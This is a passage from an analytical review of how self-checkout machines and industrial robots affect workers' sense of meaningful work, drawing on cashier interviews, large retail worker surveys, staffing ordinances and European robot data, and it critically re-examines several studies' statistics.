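The cashiers also blamed themselves for their physical needs and limits. Annick once had to close her till for three minutes to go to the toilet, since nobody could replace her, and the customers grumbled. When Stéphanie told her manager that two eyes were not enough to watch four machines, the manager replied that she needed glasses, treating a staffing problem as a defect in the employee. Yet the interviewees almost never mentioned that machines also stop working, for example when they break down or the power fails.

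Most of the BigGrocery cashiers seem to have idealised the machine and found fault with themselves, but the American cashiers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed readily blamed it for mistakes in front of customers. Finding fault with a superior rival may protect people's self-esteem. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, summarises an experiment in which 797 people imagined having played in a poker tournament against a human or an AI. Those who imagined losing to the AI trusted it less afterwards and thought it less competent.

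### Who felt it less

Nadine's impression was that the colleagues who liked the new arrangement were usually young and had student jobs. "It's a quick little job for them, but it's a job for us," she said. Among the interviewees, the more senior cashiers were especially afraid of having to become like the machines, while the less experienced ones were often more pragmatic. Alain, one of the pragmatic ones, expected the company to retrain them and the job to bring new things to learn. However, even the less experienced interviewees had worked for several years, as had all thirteen.

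Tenure may matter mainly because long-serving cashiers tend to identify with the job. Christian came from a family of cashiers and was proud of it. He thought the move from scanning items to monitoring self-checkouts was hard for someone who identified with the job, but that people who had never wanted to be cashiers wouldn't care which they did. Mathieu had come to the supermarket after a factory changed its machinery and needed fewer workers. He felt little stress about self-checkout and assumed he would move on again in a few years.

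Long-serving cashiers also remember the job before the machines arrived, while a student who started afterwards has no earlier version to miss, even if she cares about doing the job well. Thirteen interviews cannot separate the effect of identifying with the job from the effect of having known it when it was better.

A third possibility is that long service had given some cashiers a higher standing to lose. Annick said that she was "no longer the most infallible", which suggests that she used to think she was. *More to Lose*, a paper based on five studies, reports that employees with a high performance ranking had worse attitudes towards the introduction of a powerful AI aid in the area where they excelled. The studies support the idea only indirectly, because they used a weight-guessing simulation, people's memories of their job tasks and an imagined workplace, and they concern attitudes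 before an AI aid arrives.

### How much thirteen interviews can support

The interviews are good evidence that some cashiers compare themselves with the machine and feel diminished by it, but eight out of thirteen people at one company is too narrow a basis for estimating how common this is among cashiers in general.

The cashiers were also recalling changes over many years. Clémence looked back to the early 1990s, and Nadine to ten years earlier, when work was "more convivial". Nostalgia could account for some of the contrast, since people may forget the rude customers and long queues. Sandrine also complained that customers were always on their phones, which would have made them less talkative even without self-checkout machines.

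Management is another possible cause of the self-doubt. Samuel said that his manager sometimes used the security cameras to check whether he was working fast enough, and then told him that he talked too much. He thought she would have been less blunt in the past. Such monitoring could make cashiers doubt themselves even in a store without self-checkout. The researchers had no comparison store with similar managers but no self-checkout, so they could not tell how much of the self-doubt came from the machines.

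Moulaï's experience as a cashier probably helped the cashiers speak openly and meant they didn't have to explain the technical side of the job. It may also have encouraged them to complain to someone they expected to sympathise. A second French-speaking author coded the transcripts independently, which reduces the risk of relying on one person's reading of the answers but doesn't correct for the influence of the questions. The interviews covered the cashiers' idea of the ideal worker and how they rated their own performance since the machines came, so some may have compared themselves with the machine because the questions prompted it. This is a more serious problem than the small sample, because the comparison is the study's main finding. Details such as Simon's remark about customers' patience are harder to explain this way, because no question about ideal workers would have suggested them.

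In HR Magazine, Moulaï and the neuroscientist Newton Howard later recommended that employers ask workers how they experience their core tasks before and after new technology arrives. They also suggested letting workers choose some aspects of how employers introduce it. A survey beforehand would have given the BigGrocery study the baseline it lacked.

### Tests on larger groups

No larger study appears to have tested the whole sequence among cashiers, from the new standard to the devalued friendliness and the self-doubt. Several experiments have tested the central link, that people think less of themselves or their work after comparing themselves with a better machine. The results mostly support this, though comparison with human rivals can have much the same effect.

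In *Who's Better?*, Yaar and Erel (2025) asked 66 students to look for symbols on ten cubes while a robotic dog did a separate search beside them. The dog finished before, after or at the same time as the student. Students who finished after the dog had lower self-esteem and less belief in their own abilities than the others, and they counted the symbols less accurately. There was no manager, customer or prize, so working next to a faster machine was apparently enough to cause these effects. But each group had only 22 students, and a short search task is weak evidence of how someone feels after years in a job.

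*Thinking Skills Don't Protect Service Workers from Replacement by Artificial Intelligence* (Vorobeva, El Fassi and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing the idea on service workers. In one experiment, 331 people wrote about either the technical or the social side of their job. Some then read a reminder that AI can do such work and might be seen as a threat to replace people. Among those who read it, the technical group expected to perform slightly worse than the social group (average scores of 7.18 and 7.61). Without the reminder, the two groups' scores were almost identical. The reminder's effect on the gap between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

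The same experiment measured how able people felt, which is closer to what the cashiers described, but that result is hard to use. Vorobeva and her co-authors write that the technical group felt less able when reminded of AI, but the averages they print show the opposite, 7.44 for the technical group and 6.31 for the social group. They may have mixed up the figures for two of their measures.

The researchers' last experiment measured performance directly. They had 585 service workers play a game of recognising emotions from facial expressions. Everyone played the same game, but the researchers told some players that it relied on technical skills and others that it relied on social skills. They also told some players that their opponent was an AI, others that it was a person with strong analytical skills, and the rest that it was a person with strong emotional skills.

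| Supposed opponent | Correct answers, "technical" game | Correct answers, "social" game |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 88.2% | 97.3% |
| Analytical person | 91.0% | 95.4% |
| Emotionally skilled person | 96.0% | 90.9% |

Players did worse when they thought their opponent was better at the relevant skill, whether that opponent was an AI or a person. About half of those with a supposedly human opponent believed afterwards that they had played an AI, but excluding them did not change the pattern.

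The BigGrocery cashiers knew they were better with people than the self-checkout machines were, but they no longer believed that customers or managers counted this as part of doing the job well. That may explain why their social skills didn't protect them, though the results above seem to imply that they should have. In the game, the researchers told the "social" group that social skill was what mattered. Being better than a machine at something probably helps a worker's confidence only if somebody at work values it.

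How employers evaluate people may therefore make a difference. *Beaten by a bot?*, by Zhao, Leonardelli and Zhang, describes five experiments with more than 2,500 participants in China and Canada. People who imagined getting lower performance ratings than robots felt that their jobs were under threat and reported less job satisfaction and commitment to the company. Morale also suffered when they imagined that human colleagues had outperformed them. Their attitudes no longer suffered when the researchers told them that the company would evaluate and reward them as part of a human-robot team, though they still worried about being replaced. Participants only imagined these situations, and nobody has tested this at a supermarket checkout.

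Some evidence conflicts with this. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people felt less threat to their sense of self when a machine replaced them than when another person did, although they saw a greater threat to their economic future. The BigGrocery results may differ because its cashiers kept their jobs and had to work next to the machines every day.

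Working next to robots isn't always discouraging either. *Long-term effects of AI-Powered robots on employee creativity in the hospitality industry* surveyed 109 hospitality employees who dealt with AI-powered robots every day, once a week for five weeks. More exposure to the robots went with more engagement in the work and less emotional exhaustion. The employees may have seen the robots as help rather than as rivals. Wang, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Robot Anthropomorphism and Job Insecurity*, summarise seven studies, some with call-centre workers and nurses, in which human-like robots made people feel less secure in their jobs because people saw the robots as competitors. The effect was weaker when people and robots had distinct roles or worked together.

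A self-checkout machine stands a few metres from the tills and handles the same transactions as a cashier, though it looks nothing like a person. Sabrina compared her job with an engineer's. She said a computer assists the engineer, while the machines at BigGrocery were more like colleagues who did the cashiers' work better than they could.

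## What surveys of self-checkout workers show

Two surveys of thousands of retail workers show better than the interviews how often self-checkout coincides with overwork or rude customers. However, they mostly measure working conditions, not whether people find the job satisfying or meaningful. Research on older workers comes closer to measuring satisfaction, but it groups self-checkout with other technology.

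### Understaffed stores and disrespectful customers

The Shift Project, a research group based at Harvard and the University of California San Francisco, surveys hourly workers at large US retail and food-service companies twice a year. In 2024 Nayun Eom and Daniel Schneider used its data to compare workers in stores with self-checkout to workers in stores without it. Each comparison covers between 12,000 and 15,500 people.

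The group recruits workers through Facebook and Instagram adverts aimed at employees of particular companies, and enters those who finish the survey in a draw for a $500 gift card. Workers with a grievance may be more likely to click on these adverts, which would make conditions look worse everywhere. This would distort the comparison only if it happened more among workers with self-checkout than among those without it. Eom and Schneider got similar results when they weighted the sample to match US service workers in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but this weighting can't correct for grievances.

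About 30 percent of the workers reported self-checkout in their workplace, ranging from 58 percent in grocery stores to 5 percent in clothing shops. Of the workers with self-checkout, 29 percent said their store always had too few people to get all the work done, compared with 23 percent of those without it. Including those who said "often" raises the figures to 61 and 52 percent.

These figures account for many differences between the two groups, including age, education, union coverage, length of service, wages, notice of schedules and paid sick leave. However, Eom and Schneider list no adjustment for the company or type of store, and staffing varies widely between chains. At Trader Joe's, 3 percent of workers said their store was always understaffed, against 47 percent at the pharmacy chain CVS. Costco has self-checkout, yet its figure was 22 percent, slightly below the average for stores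 without the machines. Some of the six-point gap may therefore come from differences between companies that buy self-checkout and those that don't.

Workers in understaffed stores reported much worse treatment from customers. In stores that were always understaffed, 26 percent of workers said customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 25 percent said customers often or always bullied them. In other stores, the figures were 12 and 11 percent. Respect from customers is part of what Smids and colleagues call recognition, so this finding is the survey's closest link to meaningful work.

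Workers with self-checkout were 14 percent more likely than others to say that customers rarely or never respected them, and 12 percent more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them. These are relative increases, so if 15 in 100 workers without self-checkout reported little respect, about 17 in 100 workers with it would.

### How much of the disrespect comes from understaffing

Eom and Schneider conclude that self-checkout often leads to understaffing, which leads to more disrespect and bullying. Readers can roughly check this explanation against their published figures.

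Self-checkout is associated with six more workers in every 100 being in understaffed stores. Workers in always understaffed stores are 14 percentage points more likely to get little respect than workers in adequately staffed ones. If self-checkout affected respect only through understaffing, it should raise the share of workers who get little respect by about 0.8 points (6 percent of 14).

The total difference is larger. In stores without self-checkout, 23 percent of workers are always understaffed and 77 percent are not, so we would expect about 15.2 percent to get little respect (0.23 × 26 + 0.77 × 12). A 14 percent increase on that is 2.1 percentage points. The same calculation for bullying gives a total difference of 1.7 points.

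| | Little respect from customers | Frequent bullying by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra understaffing with self-checkout | 6 points | 6 points |
| Extra mistreatment where always understaffed | 14 points | 14 points |
| Expected increase through understaffing | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Total increase with self-checkout | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Share that understaffing explains | about 40% | just under 50% |

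Understaffing, as the survey measures it, thus explains less than half of the difference. The calculation assumes that understaffing causes the mistreatment, and does so equally in stores with and without self-checkout. It also combines figures from survey rounds with different respondents. Only one round included the questions on self-checkout, staffing and customers together. Eom and Schneider could have used that round to test the whole chain, from self-checkout to understaffing to mistreatment, on the same workers, but they report no such test.

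The true share could be higher or lower. "Always" is a crude cut-off that misses a store going from "sometimes" to "often" short of people, even if its customers get angrier. But a worker who has had a bad week with customers may also give a gloomier answer about staffing, which would inflate the 14-point gap and make understaffing look more important than it is. The measured difference of 2.1 points is also subject to chance. With a sample of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4 points, assuming that 30 percent of the workers had self-checkout. Understaffing would then explain between a quarter and nearly all of it.

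The rest probably comes partly from the work itself, since attendants tend to meet customers who have just had trouble with a machine. A second attendant would shorten the customer's wait but wouldn't prevent the false alarm. Differences between chains could also explain some of the difference. Eom and Schneider counted everyone in the store, including people who stock shelves and rarely go near the machines, so the difference for attendants alone may be well over two points.

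Staffing has a much stronger link with how customers behave than self-checkout does, with a gap of 14 points for staffing and about two for self-checkout. A worker would probably get more respect in a well-staffed store with self-checkout than in a badly staffed one without it.

### How many machines one attendant can watch

Adrian Beck, an emeritus professor at the University of Leicester, surveyed attendants for *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), published by ECR Retail Loss, an industry group concerned with theft and waste. He received 6,170 usable responses from employees of nine large retailers, mostly grocers: four in the UK, two in the United States, two in Australia and one in mainland Europe.

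Employers distributed the survey to their staff through posters, a company chat forum or a computer at work. This confirmed that respondents did the job, but some may have held back criticism because the survey came from their employer. Companies willing to take part may also treat attendants better than most. Half of the responses (3,072) came from one unnamed retailer, so the averages largely reflect that company.

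The survey was partly funded by Everseen, which sells camera software that detects unscanned items at checkouts. This is a reason for caution about the survey's favourable ratings of theft-detection technology. It matters less for the workload results, where attendants mostly asked for more colleagues.

Most respondents (59 percent) usually worked alone at self-checkout. The table compares the number of machines they supervised with the number that all respondents thought one person could manage effectively.

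| Machines | Attendants who supervise this many alone | Respondents who think this many is manageable |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 28% | 53% |
| 5–6 | 34% | 31% |
| 7–8 | 22% | 10% |
| 9 or more | 16% | 6% |

Of those working alone, 38 percent had at least seven machines, but only 16 percent of all respondents considered that many manageable. Asked whether they could monitor the machines they had, 37 percent said yes, 38 percent said only when it wasn't busy, and 25 percent said no. The Grocer, a British trade magazine, reported that a majority "cannot cope", which is true only if that majority includes people who can cope when it isn't busy.

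The share of respondents who could always keep up fell from 47 percent among those with one to four machines to 26 percent among those with nine or more. Having fewer machines evidently helps, but more than half of the group with the fewest still couldn't always keep up. The number of machines is only a rough guide to workload, because four machines in a busy shop that sells alcohol can need more interventions than eight in a quiet one. Sixty-two percent of respondents said they had to check a customer's age many times an hour, and 56 percent said they had to deal with weight sensor alerts that often.

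About 87 percent of the attendants had been with the company for at least a year, which fits Mateescu and Elish's finding that stores put trusted employees on the machines. The survey included few newcomers and no one who had quit, so survivor bias may make the job look more bearable than it is. About two-thirds of the attendants spent no more than three hours at self-checkout before a break or another task. Many stores therefore already rotate people through the post, though Beck did not test whether attendants preferred this.

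Asked to rank three roles, 55 percent of attendants put helping the shopper first, 27 percent responding to alerts and 18 percent preventing misuse. Most attendants apparently still see their job as serving customers, even though many of the American cashiers in Moradi and colleagues' interviews described the role as closer to policing. The findings are compatible because people can regard helping as the point of their job and still spend much of the shift clearing alarms. That mismatch may itself be frustrating.

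### Training and abuse

About a quarter of the attendants surveyed in 2022 had no training before they started on self-checkout, or weren't sure whether they had. Of those with training, 35 percent had received only about an hour, and 28 percent had received at least a day. In a 2011 survey by the same group, two-thirds of attendants had received at least a day. The two surveys may have covered different retailers, which could explain part of the fall.

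Among attendants, 42 percent of those with training felt able to monitor their machines, compared with 24 percent of those without. The figure was 53 percent for those with a day or more of training and 35 percent for those with an hour. Training may well help, but some of the gap between trained and untrained attendants is probably because employees who stepped in only during busy periods, when everyone finds it hardest to cope, were less likely to have had any training.

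Many respondents wanted to learn how to approach someone who hadn't scanned an item, fix technical faults and deal with angry customers. One wrote that customers swore and talked down to staff, and that "this happens every single shift I work on!" Good training could meet the need for competence that self-determination theory describes, but it wouldn't reduce the number of machines each attendant oversees.

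Of those who answered the question, 32 percent said that violence or verbal abuse happened in their self-checkout area at least once a week. Another 24 percent said monthly, 33 percent a few times a year or less, and 11 percent never. Beck did not separate violence from verbal abuse or ask whether respondents had been the target, so the figures don't show how many attendants were themselves attacked or verbally abused.

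Attendants with more machines reported more frequent incidents. Beck warns that this is a correlation, but thinks longer waits probably make customers angrier. Stores with many machines also have more customers, so incidents could be more frequent even if customers were equally polite. Of those who worked on self-checkout every day, 44 percent reported abuse at least weekly, against 15 percent of those who did so less often. Much of this gap comes from differences in exposure, because someone who works there once a month can hardly encounter abuse every week.

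When Beck asked respondents for the single most effective way to reduce losses, 37 percent chose more staff in the area and 16 percent chose better-designed machines. Some also wanted managers to try the work, and one suggested that the store manager "work a full shift" on the self-checkouts at a busy time.

### Speed tracking and the wish to stay

Neither survey shows whether self-checkout makes workers less satisfied or more likely to leave. *New Technology, Older Workers* (Abrams, Schneider and Harknett, 2025) looks at both outcomes, using Shift Project data on service workers over 50. Older workers are an interesting test because many people hope technology will relieve physical strain and let them work longer. Self-checkout could do this by sparing cashiers the lifting and bagging.

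In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Schneider said the researchers found no evidence that sales technology such as self-checkout made older workers more satisfied or more inclined to stay. That fits the interviews with cashiers, some of whom liked the lighter work while others disliked the crowding and conflict, because these opposite effects could cancel out in an average. Another possible explanation is that self-checkout matters little to satisfaction compared with pay, hours and managers.

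The researchers found clearer links for technology that tracks how fast people work. On average, older workers whose speed was tracked were less satisfied and more likely to plan to look for another job. The link was especially strong where the employer punished slow work, and it reversed where the employer rewarded speed. Neither Schneider's interview nor the group's newsletter, Shift Project (2025), gives the size of these differences.

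One explanation is that cashiers react to being measured according to how their manager uses the measurement. Hackman and Oldham listed feedback as a feature of a motivating job, and a cashier can learn from her scans per hour that she is doing well. But if a low count brings a warning, it mainly gives her a reason to rush. The monitoring was punitive for the BigGrocery cashier whose manager checked his speed on camera.

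The result doesn't show that adding a bonus would make workers welcome tracking. Companies that reward fast workers may also pay better or have kinder managers, and the workers who earn the rewards presumably find the pace easy. Older employees who couldn't keep up may have left before the survey. Rewarding speed could also discourage the conversations with customers that many cashiers value.

Monitoring is also common outside shops. Equitable Growth (2024), a US research organisation, found in a national survey that most American workers report some form of electronic monitoring. Separately, Eom and Schneider found that service-sector workers exposed to AI reported somewhat more job insecurity, much more surveillance and less autonomy. They read this as a sign that employers use AI to control how people work as well as to replace tasks.

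### New technology in work with people

A Danish study gives some reason to think the type of work matters. In *New Technology and Loss of Paid Employment among Older Workers*, Sundstrup, Meng and colleagues (2022) asked 10,320 employees aged 50 or over in 2018 whether their workplace had introduced new technology in the past two years. They then used national registers to see who was no longer in paid work in March 2020. They grouped respondents by whether their work was mainly with people, with "symbols" (office work, analysis and IT) or in production.

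| Type of work | Lost paid work by 2020 | Risk with new technology, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 9.0% | 0.74 |
| Production | 13.7% | 0.83 |
| People | 13.4% | 1.22 |

A relative risk of 1.22 means that people in service and care jobs were 22 percent more likely to lose paid work if their workplace had introduced new technology, or about 14 in 100 instead of 12. In office work, new technology was associated with a risk about a quarter lower. Sundstrup and colleagues suggest that technology may clash with the professional identity of people whose main task is human contact, and cite studies of care workers who felt it got in the way of caring. Some long-serving BigGrocery cashiers described a similar clash.

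The study is only indirect evidence about fulfilment. People could have lost paid work through dismissal, illness or early retirement, and the registers do not show which. "New technology" could be anything from a patient hoist to a payroll program. The published margins of error also look much too small. Sundstrup and colleagues give a range of 1.19 to 1.26 for work with people, but a rough calculation from the number of people involved gives about 1.0 to 1.5, which barely rules out no effect. The difference between work with people and work with symbols is large enough to remain even with the wider margins.

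Among workers with new technology, 17 percent of those in service and care thought it might make them leave work before pension age, compared with 12 to 13 percent in the other two groups. Only 12 percent of the service and care workers thought it might make them stay beyond pension age, compared with 22 percent in each of the other groups.

Workers in all three groups who said their employer had offered adequate training in the new technology were less likely to lose paid work, with an overall relative risk of 0.58. For those who had a part in how the employer introduced it, the relative risk was 0.87. Employers may have trained mainly the people they already meant to keep, which would exaggerate the benefit of training. Still, the results agree with the ECR survey on training and with the complaints of cashiers whose companies had never consulted them.

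### Retailers that cut back

Eom and Schneider note that companies cutting back on self-checkout mainly cite customer satisfaction, and they name Safeway among the US retailers that have reduced or removed machines. Employees' complaints were apparently not the reason for the cutbacks. National Seniors Australia's *Are self-service checkouts on the way out?* describes a British retailer that is replacing its machines with staffed tills.

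Retailers have a financial motive to prevent theft at self-checkout. ECR Retail Loss estimated in 2018 that a retailer with half its sales going through self-checkout could lose an additional 0.5 percent of sales. A grocer that already loses about 1.5 percent would then lose a third more, and would have to weigh that against its savings on wages.

Other chains have kept the machines and changed how they run them. International Supermarket News' *Rethinking Self-Checkouts as Supermarkets Rebalance Customer Experience, Theft Reduction and Labor Efficiency* cites Target, which aims its machines at shoppers with fewer items, and Kroger, which uses AI cameras to catch missed scans. Costco has stationed workers to check self-checkout customers' receipts.

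These changes probably affect attendants in different ways. A limit on items should mean fewer complicated problems at the machines, although it sends customers with large baskets back to the tills. Cameras may lead to more confrontations, since each flagged scan gives the attendant another reason to approach a customer. Yet 90 percent of Beck's respondents thought an alert for non-payment would be effective, perhaps because they would no longer have to watch everyone. Costco's receipt checks add human contact, but few cashiers said they missed that kind of contact.

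### Staffing laws

Unions have tried to get better staffing through legislation. An early attempt, a 2019 Oregon initiative, would have limited each grocery store to two self-checkout machines. According to the law firm Littler, it never reached the ballot, and California cities later led a revival of the idea with support from the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the main grocery workers' union.

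California's legislature considered a bill on self-checkout staffing in 2024. Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024) says the researchers supplied data for that debate and presented their findings at a press conference with union leaders. The bill did not become law. LegiScan's *CA SB442* (2025) shows that a successor, SB 442, passed the state Senate in June 2025 but stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which postponed a hearing on it that August.

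Long Beach, a city south of Los Angeles, has gone further with an ordinance for grocery and drug stores that took effect on September 21, 2025, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). Its stated aims are to improve public safety and reduce retail theft. Stores must have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines, limit self-checkout customers to 15 items, and keep certain locked-up goods out of self-checkout. LAist, a local news site, reported that the Chamber of Commerce opposed the ordinance and that at least four stores owned by Albertsons closed their self-checkout lanes in response.

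*Monday Morning Coffee* (Donegan, 2026), written for the Long Beach Post, summarised an August 2026 city memo on a survey of 13 store managers and company representatives. Ten of the 13 stores had closed self-checkout completely, and the others had restricted it. Some retailers said that customers faced longer lines and that the city's self-checkout rules would affect whether they opened more stores there.

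Labour representatives told the city that the law had lightened their members' workload, improved service and made stores safer. This is the only evidence so far of an effect on workers, and it comes from organisations that campaigned for the law. The city surveyed managers and spoke to union officials, but the memo contains no survey of cashiers. Longer lines could make cashiers' work harder unless the stores opened enough extra tills. Cashiers who preferred self-checkout duty can no longer do it in most of these stores.

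Because of the closures, Long Beach also has not shown what self-checkout is like with enough staff, which is the change attendants asked for. The required ratio is stricter than many of them wanted. In Beck's survey, 47 percent of respondents thought one person could manage five or more machines. A looser ratio might have kept more machines open and still helped attendants who oversee seven or nine, though stores may instead have closed their machines because of the item limit or the threat of lawsuits.

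Costa Mesa and Santa Ana have followed Long Beach. Costa Mesa's rules took effect on April 20, 2026, and the council will review their effects in 2027, according to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* page. In October 2026, a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one human cashier for every three machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*). Massachusetts and Connecticut have considered stricter bills. These would allow eight machines per store and two per attendant, and require one staffed till for every two machines, according to a National Law Review summary.

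Rhode Island is the first state to enact a self-checkout staffing ratio. Its *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, limits the number of machines in a grocery store and the workload of the employees who monitor them, according to the law firm Ogletree. The sponsors said they were concerned that self-checkout can overtax workers and frustrate shoppers, Payments Dive reports. Researchers could get the comparison that Long Beach lacks by surveying the state's attendants and cashiers before the law takes effect and again a year later.

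## Industrial robots and the meaning of work in Europe

Research on factory robots covers many more workers than research on self-checkout, and some of it measures meaningful work directly. Nikolova and colleagues combined surveys of about 26,000 workers in 20 European countries with counts of robots in 14 industries. They concluded that robots make work less meaningful and reduce workers' autonomy. However, the losses in their data are much smaller than the figure they publicised, and may partly reflect pre-existing differences between industries.

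### How the researchers measured robots and meaning

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves along at least three axes, such as an arm that welds car bodies or packs boxes. A conveyor belt does not count. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, estimates how many robots each industry uses in each country. In 2020, makers of cars and other transport equipment had 629 robots per 10,000 workers, food and drink companies had 74, farms had 6 and construction companies had about 1.

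The workers' answers come from the European Working Conditions Survey. The researchers turned them into four scores, each with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of workers fall between 40 and 60 on each.

| Score | What workers reported | Published change when robotisation doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful work | How often they feel they do useful work, and work well done | −0.9% |
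| Autonomy | Whether they can choose or change the order, methods and speed of their tasks | −1.0% |
| Competence | Whether they have the right skills, solve unforeseen problems and learn new things | −0.7% |
| Relatedness | How often their colleagues and manager help and support them | −0.3% |

"Robotisation" here means the increase in robots per 10,000 workers over the four years ending the year before each survey. The researchers used the number of workers in 2000 throughout, so that layoffs alone wouldn't raise an industry's figure.

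The results for competence and relatedness are weaker than the other two. The 2021 survey left out the competence questions, and the answers from earlier years were not very consistent with each other, with a reliability score of 0.42 when researchers usually want at least 0.7. The link with relatedness was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for events that affected each country in each survey year.

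### Separating robots from other causes

Robots and unfulfilling work can be correlated even if the robots aren't the cause. An Italian food company might buy robots because it can't keep staff in tedious jobs, in which case the work lacked meaning before the robots arrived. A company that is doing well might buy robots and treat its employees better at the same time, which would hide any harm the robots caused.

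Nikolova and colleagues tried to solve this problem with an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause, here the robots, but has no other connection with the outcome. They used the growth of robots in the same industry in the other countries. When better packing robots come on the market, food companies across Europe tend to buy them, regardless of how workers in Italy feel about their jobs.

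To predict robot growth in the Italian food industry, for example, the researchers used robot growth in food industries elsewhere. They then checked whether workers scored lower on meaning where predicted growth was higher. An Italian company that buys robots because of its own staffing problems doesn't change the prediction for Italy, so its purchase can't distort the result. This method gave an estimated loss of meaning of 0.447 points for each unit on the robot scale, while a direct comparison gave 0.252.

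The method can still give wrong results if something else affects the same industry in many countries, and no test can fully rule this out. For example, cheap imports could lead textile companies across Europe to buy robots and also make their workers doubt that the work is worthwhile.

Permanent differences between industries are a bigger concern. Nikolova and colleagues adjusted for each worker's country, occupation, education and several other characteristics, but did not give each industry its own baseline. In 2021, the average score for meaning was 51 in education and research and 48 in the car industry. If building cars already felt less meaningful than teaching before there were any robots, the estimated effect of robots would include part of that gap. The instrument doesn't remove this bias, because carmakers in other countries also add many robots.

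In a December 2023 version of the paper, Nikolova and colleagues adjusted for how easily companies could move each industry's work abroad. The estimated loss of meaning fell by about a third, from 0.459 to 0.313 points, but remained statistically significant. Industries also differ in other ways, so better adjustments might reduce the estimate further.

The instrument is also nearly the same across countries within each industry and year, so the data contain only about 42 largely separate comparisons (14 industries in three survey years). The published margins of error may therefore be too narrow.

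### How large the loss of meaning is

The study's most prominent figure is a projection for the food industry. Nikolova and colleagues estimated that if the food industry had as many robots per worker as the car industry, meaningfulness would fall by 6.8 percent and autonomy by 7.5 percent. They called the drop in meaning "staggering" in a Brookings summary for a general audience, *Robots make your work less meaningful*, but their model implies a drop of only about 1.9 percent.

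The car industry has 8.5 times as many robots per worker as the food industry, which is an increase of 750 percent. The researchers multiplied 750 by 0.009, the percentage by which meaning falls when robotisation rises by 1 percent. That rate holds only for small changes, because the model does not use the robot figures directly. It uses their inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves much like a logarithm for positive numbers, as IFPRI's *New methods aren't always silver bullets* explains:

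**asinh(R) = ln(R + √(R² + 1))**

On a logarithmic scale, going from 20 to 40 robots has the same effect as going from 200 to 400, so each additional robot matters less than the one before. For values of R above about 10, doubling R adds about 0.69 to the result. Doubling R therefore lowers the score by 0.447 × 0.69 = 0.31 points, which is 0.6 percent of the average score of 50, not 0.9 percent. Multiplying R by 8.5 adds about 2.14, so the loss is 0.447 × 2.14 = 0.96 points, or 1.9 percent.

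One could also correct the projection by treating the 8.5-fold difference as 3.1 doublings of 0.9 percent each, which gives 2.8 percent. This is closer but still too high, because the 0.9 percent figure contains the same error.

| Difference in robots | Published loss of meaning | Loss implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 4.9 times as many (average growth, 2005–2020) | 3.5% | 1.4% |
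| 8.5 times as many (from food to cars) | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| 15.5 times as many (from farming to plastics and chemicals) | 13% | 2.5% |

The same correction reduces the projected loss of autonomy from 7.5 to 2.2 percent. The loss of meaning ranges from about 1.2 to 2.6 percent when only sampling error is counted.

The published projection also compares total numbers of robots, although the model uses four-year increases. This makes little difference, because the car industry also added roughly 8.5 times as many robots as the food industry between 2016 and 2020 (about 171 per 10,000 workers, compared with about 20). If food companies instead added enough robots to match carmakers within four years, an increase of 555 per 10,000 workers, the model would predict a loss of about 3 percent.

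Another weakness is that half of the 14 industries added fewer than 10 robots per 10,000 workers between 2016 and 2020, and IFPRI notes that the inverse hyperbolic sine function is distorted for values under 10. *Elasticities and the Inverse Hyperbolic Sine Transformation* (Wichman and Bellemare, 2019) found that how researchers transform their data can substantially change the resulting percentages.

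Even the corrected percentage is hard to interpret because the average of 50 is arbitrary. With an average of 100 and the same spread, the same loss would be 1 percent. The standard deviation is a better guide, and a loss of 0.96 points is about a tenth of one. That is about a third of the gap in meaning between education and the car industry. If scores follow a bell curve, a random worker from the less robotised industry would find work more meaningful than a random worker from the more robotised one about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

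### Who loses autonomy

The researchers also checked whether the effect depended on workers' tasks. The table applies their estimates to the same 8.5-fold difference in robotisation.

| Workers who | Change in autonomy (points) | Change in meaning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| make repetitive hand or arm movements | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| do not | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| work with computers | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| do not | −2.8 | −0.9 |
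| deal with customers, patients or pupils | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| do not | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Almost all of the loss of autonomy occurs among workers who do repetitive tasks or don't use a computer. Workers who don't do repetitive tasks lose so little that the result could be due to chance. Better-educated workers also lose less autonomy than others.

Nikolova and colleagues interpret computer use as a sign that someone controls the machines instead of following them. That would fit the hospital pharmacy, where technicians who repaired the robot benefited and assistants who loaded it were worse off. But the survey records only whether people work with computers. An accountant at a car company works with a computer but may never go near a robot. The result might therefore mean that robots have little effect on office staff, not that operating a robot protects a worker's autonomy.

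The loss of meaning, by contrast, is about the same whether or not people do repetitive tasks or use a computer at work. The researchers suggest that people find meaning in the goals they pursue at work more than in particular tasks. Another possible explanation is that robots don't cause the loss. If robots made work less meaningful by changing people's tasks, the loss should be largest among the people whose tasks they change. But it is nearly as large among computer users, which looks more like a long-standing difference between industries.

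The evidence on autonomy is more convincing because the loss is largest among the people most likely to work alongside robots, but it has a similar weakness. Assembly lines set the pace of repetitive work in car plants before robots arrived, whereas bricklayers, whose work is also repetitive, have more control over their speed.

Contact with customers did not protect workers. In the published version, workers who deal with customers lost about twice as much meaning as those who don't. This difference is statistically significant, although Nikolova and colleagues write that client work did not alter any of the effects. The difference in autonomy between the two groups could be due to chance.

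A separate paper, *Just Another Cog in the Machine* (Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen, 2023), examined how robots changed workers' tasks. It found that robots reduced physically demanding work, as optimists expect, but also made tasks more routine, with less mental challenge and less contact with other people. Highly skilled and educated workers lost the most contact. These findings support Braverman's prediction more than Marx's hope, though this study also looks at robots in whole industries, not at individual workers who use them.

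### What changed between versions of the paper

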